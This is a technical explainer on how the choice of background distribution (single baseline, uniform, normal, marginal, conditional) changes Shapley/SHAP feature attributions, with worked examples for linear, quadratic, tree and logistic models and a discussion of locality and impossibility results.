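# How the Assumed Distribution of Feature Perturbations Changes Shapley Attributions

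## Shapley attributions and the values given to absent features

A Shapley attribution is a score for how much one input feature contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 30% risk of default, while the average applicant gets 12%. Shapley attributions divide the 18-point difference among the model's inputs, such as income, debts and credit history. Features that raised the predicted risk get positive scores, and features that lowered it get negative ones. The rule for dividing the difference comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide what a group earns together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the rule's best-known use in machine learning.

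A Shapley method measures a feature's contribution by comparing the model's output when the feature has its real value with the output when it has some other value. The user chooses the distribution that those other values come from, often by accepting the software's default without noticing. Two analysts who use different distributions can therefore report different scores for the same prediction from the same model, even if neither makes a mistake.

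### The Shapley value

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Write v(S) for the profit when the group S turns up. If employee j joins them, profit changes by v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). That change depends on who is already there (a second driver adds little if there is only one van), so no single comparison can settle what j deserves. Shapley's answer is a weighted average over every group that j could join:

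$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here N is the set of all d players and |S| is the number of players in S. If the players enter one at a time in random order, the weight of S is the probability that exactly the members of S enter before j. φ_j is therefore the average change that j causes on entering, over all d! orderings. With three players, the empty group and the group of both other players each have weight 1/3, and the two groups containing one other player each have weight 1/6.

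Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, carried over to predictions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole gain from having everyone present.
- **Symmetry:** two players who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
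- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if the values of two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

The sum over all groups takes a lot of computation, and earlier explanation methods avoided it by changing one feature at a time. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show the problem with this approach using the logical expression "1 OR 1", whose result is 1. If either value is hidden, the result is still 1, so a one-at-a-time method assigns no importance to either value. This is absurd, and the error is revealed only by hiding both values at once.

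### Why a model cannot leave a feature out

To explain a prediction, the method treats the features as the players and the model's output as the profit. A coalition S is a set of features that keep their values from the instance x, the input whose prediction the method explains. The features outside S are absent.

Most models are not defined for inputs with absent features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of 26 explanation methods, points out that a trained model f maps a complete list of feature values to an output, whereas a Shapley calculation needs a function that accepts any subset of them. A linear regression that uses income, for example, returns no output when income is missing. In a 2009 method, Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a separate model on every subset of features, but ten features already have 1,024 subsets. Chen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that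 the retrained models are not the model the user wanted to understand.

The usual solution is to replace the values of absent features. In the simplest version, the replacements all come from one fixed input, the baseline b, so v(S) is the model's output on a hybrid of x and b. For example, the two-feature model f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂, the instance x = (3, 2) and the baseline b = (1, 0) give four hybrids, one for each coalition.

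| Features kept from the instance | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0) | 2 |
| feature 1 | (3, 0) | 6 |
| feature 2 | (1, 2) | 4 |
| both | (3, 2) | 12 |

Feature 1 adds 4 if it enters first (from 2 to 6) and 8 if it enters second (from 4 to 12), so φ₁ = 6. Feature 2 adds 2 if it enters first and 6 if it enters second, so φ₂ = 4. The two attributions sum to 10, which is 12 − 2, as efficiency requires.

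For the same model and instance, changing the baseline to (0, 0) gives φ₁ = 9 and φ₂ = 3. Changing it to (3, 0) gives φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = 6, which reverses the ranking. Feature 1 gets zero because it has the same value in the instance and the baseline, so switching it does not change the model's output.

Even with a baseline that looks neutral, attributions can depend on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zeros as the baseline. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if "male" is coded as 0, but −10 in an otherwise equivalent model where "male" is coded as 1.

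Most users therefore replace the single baseline with many, and average. Let P be the background distribution, the distribution from which the absent features take their values, and let Z be a draw from it. The value function is then

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim P}\big[f(x_S, Z_{\bar S})\big]$$

where x_S holds the instance's values for the features in S and Z_S̄ holds the drawn values for the rest. With every feature present, v(N) is the prediction f(x). With none present, v(∅) is the model's average output over the background. Efficiency now says that the attributions add up to the prediction minus that average, which means that the background also determines the total that the features have to share.

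Shapley attributions satisfy the four axioms for any such v, but the axioms apply to the game v, which depends on both the model and the background. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) argues that published methods all cite Shapley's uniqueness theorem yet produce very different scores, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". This slightly overstates the problem, since the theorem does determine a single set of attributions once v is fixed, but it doesn't determine which v to use.

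### Estimating attributions by sampling

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v(S) for all 2^d coalitions, each averaged over the background. With thirty features, that is more than a billion averages. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) turned the random-ordering description of the Shapley value into a sampling procedure. The following version scores all features together.

1. Draw a random ordering of the features.
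2. Draw a row z from the background distribution and run the model on it.
3. Go through the ordering, switch one feature at a time from its value in z to its value in x, and run the model after each switch.
4. Credit each change in the output to the feature just switched.
5. Repeat many times and average the changes for each feature.

If step 2 produces the row (0, 0) for the example model and the ordering puts feature 2 first, the inputs are (0, 0), (0, 2), (3, 2) and the outputs are 0, 0, 12. Feature 2 therefore gets 0 and feature 1 gets 12. In the opposite ordering, the middle input is (3, 0) and the outputs are 0, 6, 12, so each feature gets 6. Averaging over the two orderings gives 9 for feature 1 and 3 for feature 2, which are the exact attributions for that baseline.

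The published algorithm treats each feature separately and runs the model only on the two inputs just before and after that feature is switched, which saves computation when one feature matters most. With both methods, the averages approach the exact attributions as the number of draws grows. Only step 2 uses the background. Changing the source of its rows requires no other changes to the code, and the averages will converge just as reliably, but to different attributions.

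Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, computes the same attributions by regression. It represents each coalition as a row with a one for each present feature and a zero for each absent one, computes v(S) for a selection of coalitions, and fits a linear model that predicts v(S) from these rows. For the fitted coefficients to be the attributions, the regression must give a coalition of size s the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, coalitions of one or three features get weight 1/4 and coalitions of two get 1/8, so the nearly empty and nearly full coalitions count most. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the attributions to obey efficiency. Because one regression estimates all the attributions together, Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than ordering-based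 sampling for similar accuracy in Lundberg and Lee's tests. It still fills absent features from a background, so its attributions depend on which background is used.

### An average over single baselines

A short identity explains why the background has such a hold on the result. Write φ_j(x; b) for the attribution of feature j under the single baseline b, and φ_j(x; P) for its attribution under the background P. Then

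$$\phi_j(x; P) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim P}\big[\phi_j(x; b)\big]$$

The attribution under a background P is the average of the attributions under each baseline in it. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove this in two steps. First, the value function under P is by definition the average of the single-baseline value functions. Second, the Shapley formula is a sum of values with fixed weights, so averaging before or after applying it gives the same attribution. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, derive the same result from the regression behind Kernel SHAP, so the result does not depend on the estimation method.

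The "1 OR 1" example, which has four possible baselines, provides an easy check. Each feature gets 1/2 against (0, 0) and 0 against the other three, where the result is already 1. A background that weights the four baselines equally should therefore yield 1/8 per feature, which is the value Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate directly.

In the two-feature model, the mix of background rows alone can determine which feature ranks as more important. The baseline (0, 0) gave attributions of 9 and 3, and the baseline (3, 0) gave 0 and 6. A background with three quarters of its rows at (0, 0) and one quarter at (3, 0) gives 6.75 and 3.75, so feature 1 ranks first. With the proportions reversed, the attributions are 2.25 and 5.25, so feature 2 ranks first. With equal proportions, both attributions are 4.5.

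These figures are exact and were computed without sampling, so a longer run would not change them. In statistics, the estimand is the exact quantity that a computation is meant to approximate. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the background distribution as part of the estimand, because a different background defines a different value function and so a different set of target attributions. Using more orderings and more background rows reduces sampling error but does not change the target.

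Because the attribution is an average over baselines, contributions cancel when a feature pushes the prediction up relative to some baselines and down relative to others. Merrick and Taly found an example in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of day had an average attribution of only 3, yet it had the largest absolute attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual baselines.

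### The main kinds of background

Six kinds of background cover most of what analysts use on tabular data.

- **Single baseline:** one fixed input, such as all zeros or the column means, supplies every absent value.
- **Uniform:** each absent feature takes any value in its range with equal probability, independently of the others.
- **Normal:** each absent feature takes a draw from a bell curve with a chosen mean and standard deviation. In an instance-centred normal, the mean is the instance's own value.
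- **Joint marginal:** the absent features take their values together from a real row of data, whatever the values of the features that are kept.
- **Product of marginals:** each absent feature takes a value from its own column, independently of every other column, as if someone had shuffled the columns separately.
- **Conditional:** the absent features take values that are plausible given the features that are kept, so that a tall person's missing weight comes from the weights of tall people.

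Terminology varies by author. Merrick and Taly use "joint-marginal" for the product of marginals and "input distribution" for the joint marginal. Attributions under the joint marginal are also called "interventional" or "marginal".

An instance-centred normal is a slightly odd entry in the list because it does not fully remove absent features. *Explaining by Removing* counts a feature as removed only if its real value has no further effect on v(S). Draws centred on the instance fail this test because they depend on the real values. LIME, another popular explanation method, fails it on tabular data for the same reason.

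Unlike draws from the other distributions, draws from the conditional distribution depend on which features the coalition keeps. There is therefore no single distribution of baselines to average over, and the identity from the previous section does not apply. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this dependence makes conditional attributions better or worse.

Merrick and Taly's example of a moving company allows several of these backgrounds to be compared on one prediction. A model outputs 1 (hire) if an applicant is male and lifts well, and 0 otherwise. Among past applicants, 50% were men who lift well, 40% were men who do not, 10% were women who do not, and none were women who do. The prediction to be explained is for a man who lifts well. The attributions in the first line of the table, for a baseline who is neither male nor a good lifter, follow from the Shapley formula, and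 the others are Merrick and Taly's.

| Background | Average output, v(∅) | Attribution to "male" | Attribution to "good lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Product of marginals | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Joint marginal | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Conditional | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

The model treats its two inputs the same way, and under the first two backgrounds they get equal credit. Under the other three, lifting gets nearly all the credit because nine in ten applicants were men, so a switch to "male" seldom changes anything, while only half were good lifters. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could find the joint-marginal row reassuring, even though the model rejects every woman. The row is calculated correctly, but it measures how this man differs from past applicants, who were mostly men too.

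### From uniform draws to SHAP

The early papers used different background distributions, and some of the later confusion goes back to them. After the retraining method of 2009, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) kept the model fixed and assumed a uniform distribution of feature values. They said they wanted to make no assumption about the prior relevance of any particular value. The drawback is that rare and common values count equally.

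Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013, in print 2014) loosened the assumption in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*. They made the distribution an input to the algorithm, with the restriction that the features be independent of one another. Users could choose among many options, such as uniform draws, independent normals or separately shuffled columns. Merrick and Taly remark that they could not tell whether Štrumbelj and Kononenko meant a uniform distribution or the distribution of the data. In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick chose the product of marginals for their method, Quantitative Input Influence.

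Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper describes three ways to assign values to absent features. It defines SHAP values by the conditional expectation of the model's output given the features in the coalition, which corresponds to a conditional background. Because that expectation is hard to compute, the paper then assumes that the features are independent and draws the absent features without regard to the ones that are kept. If the model is also assumed to be linear, the draws can be replaced with their mean, which is a single baseline. The three versions agree for a linear model with independent features. Most real models are nonlinear and most datasets have dependent features, so each simplification changes the estimand. According to *Explaining by Removing*, the SHAP package defaults to the joint marginal, which is the second version, so a user who accepts the default does not get the quantity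 by which the 2017 paper defines SHAP.

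## How the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution change attributions

An analyst who draws absent features from a normal distribution has to choose a mean and a standard deviation for each feature. The mean sets where the draws cluster, and the standard deviation sets how far they spread. About 68% of draws land within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. How much these choices affect the attributions depends on the shape of the model. For example, the standard deviation has no effect on the attributions in a linear model but can reverse their signs in a curved one.

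In what follows, each absent feature j takes an independent draw Z_j from a normal distribution with mean m_j and standard deviation s_j.

### Linear terms and products

The simplest case is an additive model, in which every feature has its own term and the output is their sum: f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). While feature j is absent, its term contributes its average over the background. When j joins a coalition, the term changes to its value at the instance, and no other term moves. The change is the same for every coalition, so the Shapley average over coalitions leaves it as it is:

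$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[g_j(Z_j)\big]$$

For a linear term b_j x_j, the average over the background is b_j m_j, which gives

$$\phi_j = b_j\,(x_j - m_j)$$

In a linear model, a feature's attribution depends on the mean of the normal distribution but not on its standard deviation. Suppose a model adds 2 points for every year of age, the applicant is 50 and the background mean is 40. Age then gets a score of 20, whether the standard deviation is 1 year or 15. Drawing a baseline age of 50 instead of 40 lowers the single-baseline score by 20 points, but a draw of 30 is equally likely and raises it by 20, so the two cancel when the scores are averaged. Raising the mean to 45 halves the score to 10, and raising it to 55 changes the score to −10.

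The standard deviation also has no effect on the attributions for products of different features. Independent draws satisfy E[Z₁Z₂] = m₁m₂, so a term x₁x₂ contributes (x₁ − m₁)(x₂ + m₂)/2 to feature 1 and (x₂ − m₂)(x₁ + m₁)/2 to feature 2. The model 2x₁ + x₁x₂, which gave attributions of 6 and 4 at (3, 2) against the single baseline (1, 0), gives the same attributions under any independent normal background with means 1 and 0, whatever the standard deviations. For models built only from such terms, using one baseline at the mean takes much less computation than averaging over thousands of normal draws.

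### Squared terms

This changes as soon as a feature's own term bends. The average of Z² is m² + s², because the variance s² is by definition the average square minus the squared mean. A squared term therefore has the attribution

$$\phi_j = x_j^2 - m_j^2 - s_j^2$$

and each increase in the variance comes straight off the score. Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂ at the instance (2, 1), where the prediction is 5. Both features have mean 0 and the same standard deviation s.

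| s | Average output, v(∅) | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₁ + φ₂ | 5 − v(∅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | −5 | 1 | −4 | −4 |

The last two columns agree, so efficiency holds in every row. The model is linear in feature 2, whose score stays at 1. Feature 1 starts with the larger positive score, which falls to zero and then becomes strongly negative, even though the model and the instance stay the same. At s = 3, the prediction of 5 is below the background average of 9, so the attributions explain why the output is low.

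The two scores are equal when 4 − s² = 1, at s = √3 (about 1.73). Above that point, feature 2 has the higher score. But many analysts rank features by the absolute size of their scores, and by that measure feature 1 ranks first again once s exceeds √5 (about 2.24), where its score is negative. By absolute size, feature 1 ranks first at s = 1, second at s = 2 and first again at s = 3, so an analyst who checked only s = 1 and s = 3 would see no change in the ranking.

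At s = 2, feature 1's attribution is zero because its positive and negative single-baseline scores cancel exactly on average. About 68% of the draws lie between −2 and 2, and the instance's value of 2 raises the output relative to each of them. The other 32% give negative scores, which can be much larger in magnitude because the draw is squared. A draw of 5, for example, gives a score of −21. At s = 3, roughly half the scores are negative, and the average is −5.

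The mean m and the standard deviation s affect the attribution only through m² + s², so a change in one can offset a change in the other. Feature 1 scores 0 when m = 0 and s = 2, because large positive and negative effects cancel. It also scores 0 when m = 2 and s = 0, because the single baseline equals the instance's own value and there is no effect. The score alone doesn't distinguish these two cases.

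### A sign reversal in an insurance setting

*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) studies people who change their own data after seeing an explanation, such as insurance customers who want a lower premium. Its example is the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂², with two independent features and a customer at (16, 4). The attribution to feature 2 is the background average of x₂², minus 16.

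If x₂ is uniform between 2 and 5, that average is 13 and the score is −3. If the range is 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the score is +12. The customer would learn that feature 2 lowered the predicted risk in the first case and raised it in the second. In both cases the slope of the model at x₂ = 4 is −8, so a small increase in x₂ would lower the prediction. Vo and colleagues conclude that people cannot use a Shapley score to decide whether to increase or decrease a feature.

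That conclusion is right, and the formula for squares shows why. The score compares the customer's value with background values, and this comparison gives no information about the slope at the customer's position.

Most of the change in the example comes from the mean, not the spread. Raising the upper limit of the range from 5 to 8 moves the mean from 3.5 to 5 and the variance from 0.75 to 3. Of the 15-point change in the score, the mean accounts for 12.75 points and the variance for 2.25. Spread alone can still reverse the sign, but only over a wider range. For example, a uniform distribution from 0 to 7 keeps the mean at 3.5 and gives a score of +0.33. Normal distributions with the same means and variances would give the same scores as the uniform ones, because the expected value of a square depends only on the mean and variance.

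### Slope and curvature

The contrast between lines and squares is a special case of a general rule. For any smooth term g in an additive model, a normal background satisfies

$$\frac{\partial \phi_j}{\partial m_j} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_j'(Z_j)\big], \qquad \frac{\partial \phi_j}{\partial (s_j^2)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_j''(Z_j)\big]$$

Moving the mean changes a term's score in proportion to the term's average slope, and widening the distribution changes it in proportion to the term's average curvature. A linear term has no curvature, so the standard deviation doesn't affect its score. Widening the distribution lowers the score of a term that curves upwards and raises the score of one that curves downwards, such as a benefit with diminishing returns. For example, with mean 0, the term eˣ at x = 1 scores 1.07 when the standard deviation s is 1 and −4.67 when s is 2.

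Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, give a formula that covers linear terms, squares and products together. With independent features it reads

$$\phi_j = f_j\,(x_j-m_j) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_j-m_j)\sum_{k} f_{jk}\,(x_k-m_k) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,f_{jj}\,s_j^2$$

where f_j is the model's slope along feature j at the instance and f_jk are its second derivatives there. In the running example, feature 1 has slope 4 and second derivative 2, so its score is 4·2 − ½·2·2·2 − ½·2·s², which is again 4 − s². Only the last term contains a standard deviation, and it is feature j's own. In a model of this kind, widening one feature's distribution never changes another feature's score.

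The formula is exact for quadratic models and approximate for others. Goldwasser and Hooker derived it to reduce random error in sampled attributions. They approximate the model with a quadratic function around the instance, estimate that function's attributions from the same random coalitions they use for the model, and compare the estimates with the exact values from the formula. The error in these estimates is a guide to the error in the model's attributions.

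The correction works well only when the two sets of estimates move together, so the share of variance it removes is a rough, indirect measure of how well slopes and curvatures describe a real model. One test used a German credit dataset and drew absent features independently of the ones kept. The correction removed 83% to 94% of the sampling variance for a logistic regression, 55% to 80% for a neural network, and only 14% to 15% for a random forest, depending on the sampling method. These figures are medians over the five features with the highest attributions. A random forest averages many decision trees, whose outputs change in steps and have a slope of zero almost everywhere, so tree models need a different formula.

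### Thresholds and decision trees

The smallest possible tree has one split. Let f(x) = 1 if x is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Its average output is the probability that a draw exceeds t, which is Φ((m − t)/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For an instance above the threshold, the attribution is therefore

$$\phi = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{m-t}{s}\right)$$

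The score is the share of the background that falls on the other side of the threshold from the instance. The scores below are for t = 0.5, an instance at x = 1 and two choices of mean.

| s | φ with mean 0 | φ with mean 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

With mean 0 and a small s, nearly every draw falls below the threshold of 0.5, so the feature gets full credit for raising the output from 0 to 1. Widening the distribution lowers the score because more draws land above the threshold, where the output is already 1. With mean 1.5, widening raises the score because more draws land below the threshold. In both columns the score approaches 0.5 as s grows, since a very wide normal distribution puts about half its draws on each side of any threshold. Every instance value above the threshold gets the same score, whether x = 0.51 or x = 100.

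Whether a standard deviation is wide or narrow therefore depends on the model, specifically on how many standard deviations separate the mean from the model's threshold. A standard deviation of 0.5 would be tiny for a model that splits at 10 and large for one that splits at 0.1.

Changing the standard deviation s of the background distribution can reverse an attribution's sign if the tree splits twice on the same feature, but not if it splits only once. Suppose a tree's output is 0 up to x = 0.5, 1 between 0.5 and 1.5, and 3 above 1.5. For an instance at x = 1 and a background mean of 0, the attribution is 0.84 at s = 0.5, 0.15 at s = 2 and −0.22 at s = 5. It is negative at s = 5 because many background draws fall above 1.5, which raises the average background output above the instance's output of 1.

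Larger trees repeat this calculation at every split. In *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, Laberge and Pequignot (2022) prove why the SHAP package can quickly compute exact attributions for trees when the user supplies background rows. They write a tree's output as a sum over its leaves. Each leaf contributes its value multiplied by a 1 or 0 for each split on the path to it, so its contribution is zero unless the input meets every condition on that path.

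Consider one leaf with value v, one instance and one background row. If both meet a condition, replacing the feature's value makes no difference at that split. If neither meets it, no mixture of the two can reach the leaf, which then contributes nothing. A feature therefore gets credit from the leaf only where the instance and the row fall on opposite sides of a split. If the instance alone meets the conditions on a features, and the row alone meets those on b features, the leaf gives

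$$+\,v\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!} \quad\text{and}\quad -\,v\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

to each feature in the respective group. (A leaf also contributes nothing if one feature belongs to both groups, as can happen when a tree splits on it twice.) Averaging over background rows turns "opposite sides" into a probability, and under a normal background that probability depends on the mean and the standard deviation just as it does for a single threshold.

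In a two-split tree that outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ both exceed 0.5, and 0 otherwise, one feature's standard deviation affects the other's score, unlike in a second-degree model. Suppose the instance is at (1, 1) and both means are 0. A row that fails both conditions gives each feature 1/2, while a row that fails only one gives that feature the full 1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, each feature scores 0.49. Raising only s₂ to 2 lowers feature 2's score to 0.35, as the single-threshold formula would suggest, but it also raises feature 1's score to 0.59, although feature 1's distribution hasn't changed. This happens because more rows now pass the condition on feature 2, so feature 1 is more often solely responsible for the difference. The two scores add up to 0.94, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average output of 0.06.

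*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a collection of trees, extending every split across the full range of the features divides the space into a grid of boxes within which the attributions are constant. The attributions depend on the background only through the probability it assigns to each box, so a change in the mean or standard deviation matters only to the extent that it moves probability across a split. If the distribution is so narrow that practically all draws stay in one box, the normal background gives the same attributions as a single baseline in that box, as in the first row of the table.

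### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

Even for a model that looks linear, the standard deviation can affect attributions, depending on which output the analyst explains. A logistic regression adds up weighted features to get a score called the log-odds, then converts it into a probability along an S-shaped curve. A bank may then accept every applicant whose probability passes a cut-off. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) derives attributions for the log-odds, the probability and the accept-or-reject decision, assuming two independent normal features.

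For the log-odds they get the linear formula, with no standard deviation in it. For the probability they use the probit model, a close relative of logistic regression in which the curve is Φ. If the score in a probit model is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average probability is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(Z)] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

A larger σ shrinks the fraction, which moves the average closer to one half. For logistic regression, replacing the 1 under the root with 8/π (about 2.55) gives a good approximation of the average.

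As a result, a feature can receive credit when its value equals its mean. Take a probit model with intercept 1 and two features whose coefficients are both 1, with background means of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. For an instance at (0, 0), both attributions for the score are 0, because both features equal their means. For the probability, the formulas give attributions of 0.135 and 0.048. The predicted probability is 0.84 and the average over the background is 0.66, and by efficiency the attributions must sum to the difference. Fixing a feature at its mean removes the uncertainty it contributed, and the feature with the larger standard deviation receives more credit because fixing it removes more uncertainty.

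The effect is stronger for yes-or-no decisions. Kumar and Chandran describe a bank that accepts applicants whose log-odds are above 0. Two features each have mean 0, coefficient 1 and a value of 0.1, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 0.05. Kumar and Chandran's formula gives the first feature a score of 0.479 and the second 0.021. Knowing only that the first feature is 0.1 nearly determines the decision, because the second varies so little that it is unlikely to cancel the first, while knowing only the second feature's value leaves the decision very uncertain.

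This result is the opposite of the one for the two-split tree, where the feature with the wider distribution got less credit. That tree compared each feature separately with a threshold above its mean, while this model adds the features and then applies a single threshold. A wider distribution therefore doesn't consistently raise or lower a feature's rank.

To see how often such differences matter, Kumar and Chandran simulated a million points for each of several settings of a logistic regression. They compared log-odds attributions, which do not depend on the spread, with probability attributions. For average log-odds of 0, the figures below show how often the two sets disagreed about a sign or about which feature had the largest absolute score.

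| Standard deviations of the two weighted features | Different sign | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 3.53% |
| 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 6.95% |

A narrow distribution covers only a short, almost straight stretch of the S-curve, so the two explanations agree. A very wide one makes the curve look like a step, so the attributions for the probability nearly match those for the decision. With average log-odds of 1, the figures in the middle row rise to 10.71% and 5.53%. The simulated instances also spread out as the standard deviations grow, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of the background. The extreme settings show the limiting behavior of the formulas more than they describe ordinary data. The middle row is closer to practice, and even there most signs and most top features agree.

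### Four functions under three backgrounds

Herren and colleagues compare several kinds of term by explaining four functions of three features at the instance (1, 1, 1) under different backgrounds. Three of these backgrounds are a standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1), a single baseline that gives the same scores as a baseline of zeros, and a normal centred on the instance with standard deviation 0.25. Each table cell lists the attributions to x₁, x₂ and x₃, and "abs" means absolute value. The scores are theirs except for the 1.27, which follows from the Shapley formula.

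| Function | Standard normal | Single baseline at zero | Centred on the instance, s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ | −2.00, 1.50, 0.50 | −2.00, 1.50, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0 |
| −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 2x₂x₃ | −2.00, 0.50, −0.50 | −2.00, 0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0, 0 |
| −2 sin(x₁) + 1.5 abs(x₂) + 0.125x₃² | −1.68, 0.31, 0.00 | −1.68, 1.50, 0.12 | −0.05, 0.00, −0.01 |
| −2 sin(x₁) + 1.5 abs(x₂) + 0.125x₃² + cos(x₂x₃) | −1.69, 0.22, −0.09 | −1.68, 1.27, −0.10 | −0.05, 0.02, 0.01 |

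The first two functions contain only linear terms and a product, so the standard normal and the single baseline give identical scores. The other two contain curved terms, and the score for x₂ changes most in these. Against a baseline of zero, the absolute value of x₂ rises from 0 to 1, which gives the full score of 1.5. Under the standard normal, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the exact score is 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.30. (The published 0.31 probably reflects sampling error.) The squared term's score falls to zero because the average square is 1, which is also its value at the instance.

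The sine term's score stays at −1.68 even though sine is curved. Sine bends in opposite directions above and below zero, so with a mean of 0 the effects cancel at any standard deviation. They generally would not cancel around another mean, because the average of sin(Z) for mean m and standard deviation s is sin(m)·exp(−s²/2), which shrinks towards 0 as s grows.

Switching from the single baseline to the standard normal doesn't change which feature ranks first in any of the four functions, but it can change how important the features look relative to each other. In the function with the sine, absolute value and square, x₁ and x₂ look almost equally important against the single baseline, with scores of −1.68 and 1.50. Under the standard normal, the score of x₁ is more than five times as large as that of x₂ in absolute value. Herren and colleagues also tried a correlated normal, which gave different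 scores again, and they describe the backgrounds as "far from interchangeable".

The near-zero scores in the last column also follow from the formulas. When the mean equals the instance's value, x_j − m_j is zero, so every linear term contributes zero and any remaining score comes from curvature.

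## Normal perturbations centred on the instance being explained

Centring the normal distribution on the instance being explained is attractive because it keeps every comparison close to that instance. With the usual value function, though, the scores come out close to zero, as in the last column of the table of four functions. Researchers who want local explanations have therefore had to change the distribution, the value function, or both.

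### The case for staying local

People call SHAP a "local" explanation method because it explains one prediction at a time. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) examine how local it is, using a model that outputs 2x₂² when x₁ is above 0 and −x₂² otherwise. If x₂ = 2 and the background is a standard normal, feature 1 gets a score of 3.75 at every positive value of x₁ and −3.75 at every negative value. Its score is therefore the same at x₁ = 0.01, where a decrease of 0.01 would drop the output from 8 to −4, as at x₁ = 3, where a small change in x₁ has no effect.

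The complaint behind the example amounts to a short argument:

1. A local explanation should depend only on how the model behaves near the instance.
2. A population-wide background makes attributions depend on how the model behaves far from the instance.
3. The background should therefore cover only the instance's neighbourhood.

The model's behaviour far from the instance has some influence on the attribution, because v(S) averages the model's output over the whole background. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this influence has no limit for a flexible enough model. For any behaviour within a fixed distance of the instance, and any number, there is a model that behaves exactly that way near the instance and has that number as its attribution.

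The theorem covers every method that satisfies efficiency and, in an additive model, bases a feature's score only on that feature's own term. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the instance. The proof also requires that the background distribution put some probability outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of models include piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent.

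A one-feature case shows how the proof works. Let the background be uniform between −1 and 1, put the instance at 0.1, and let f(x) = x up to x = 0.3. Beyond 0.3, the model continues as a straight line with slope β. The attribution is

$$\phi = 0.1 - 0.1225\,(\beta - 1)$$

A slope of 1.82 beyond 0.3 gives a score of 0, a slope of −6.35 gives 1, and a slope of 9.98 gives −1. The model has slope 1 within 0.2 of the instance in all three cases, so the slope there cannot be inferred from the score.

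Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to a user who sees only the attribution and must decide between two descriptions of the model's local behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling". For any rule the user follows, the theorem implies that the worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model add up to at most 1, which is the total a coin flip achieves.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think that the problem is not confined to contrived worst cases, which may be rare. They first consider the simple family of models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For any background under which the average of xⁿ lies between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these models.

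They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tabular, and explained 20 test examples per network. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output, and the other was to tell whether the output was sensitive to such changes at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Three simpler methods did much better on some tabular tasks: the plain gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over nearby points.

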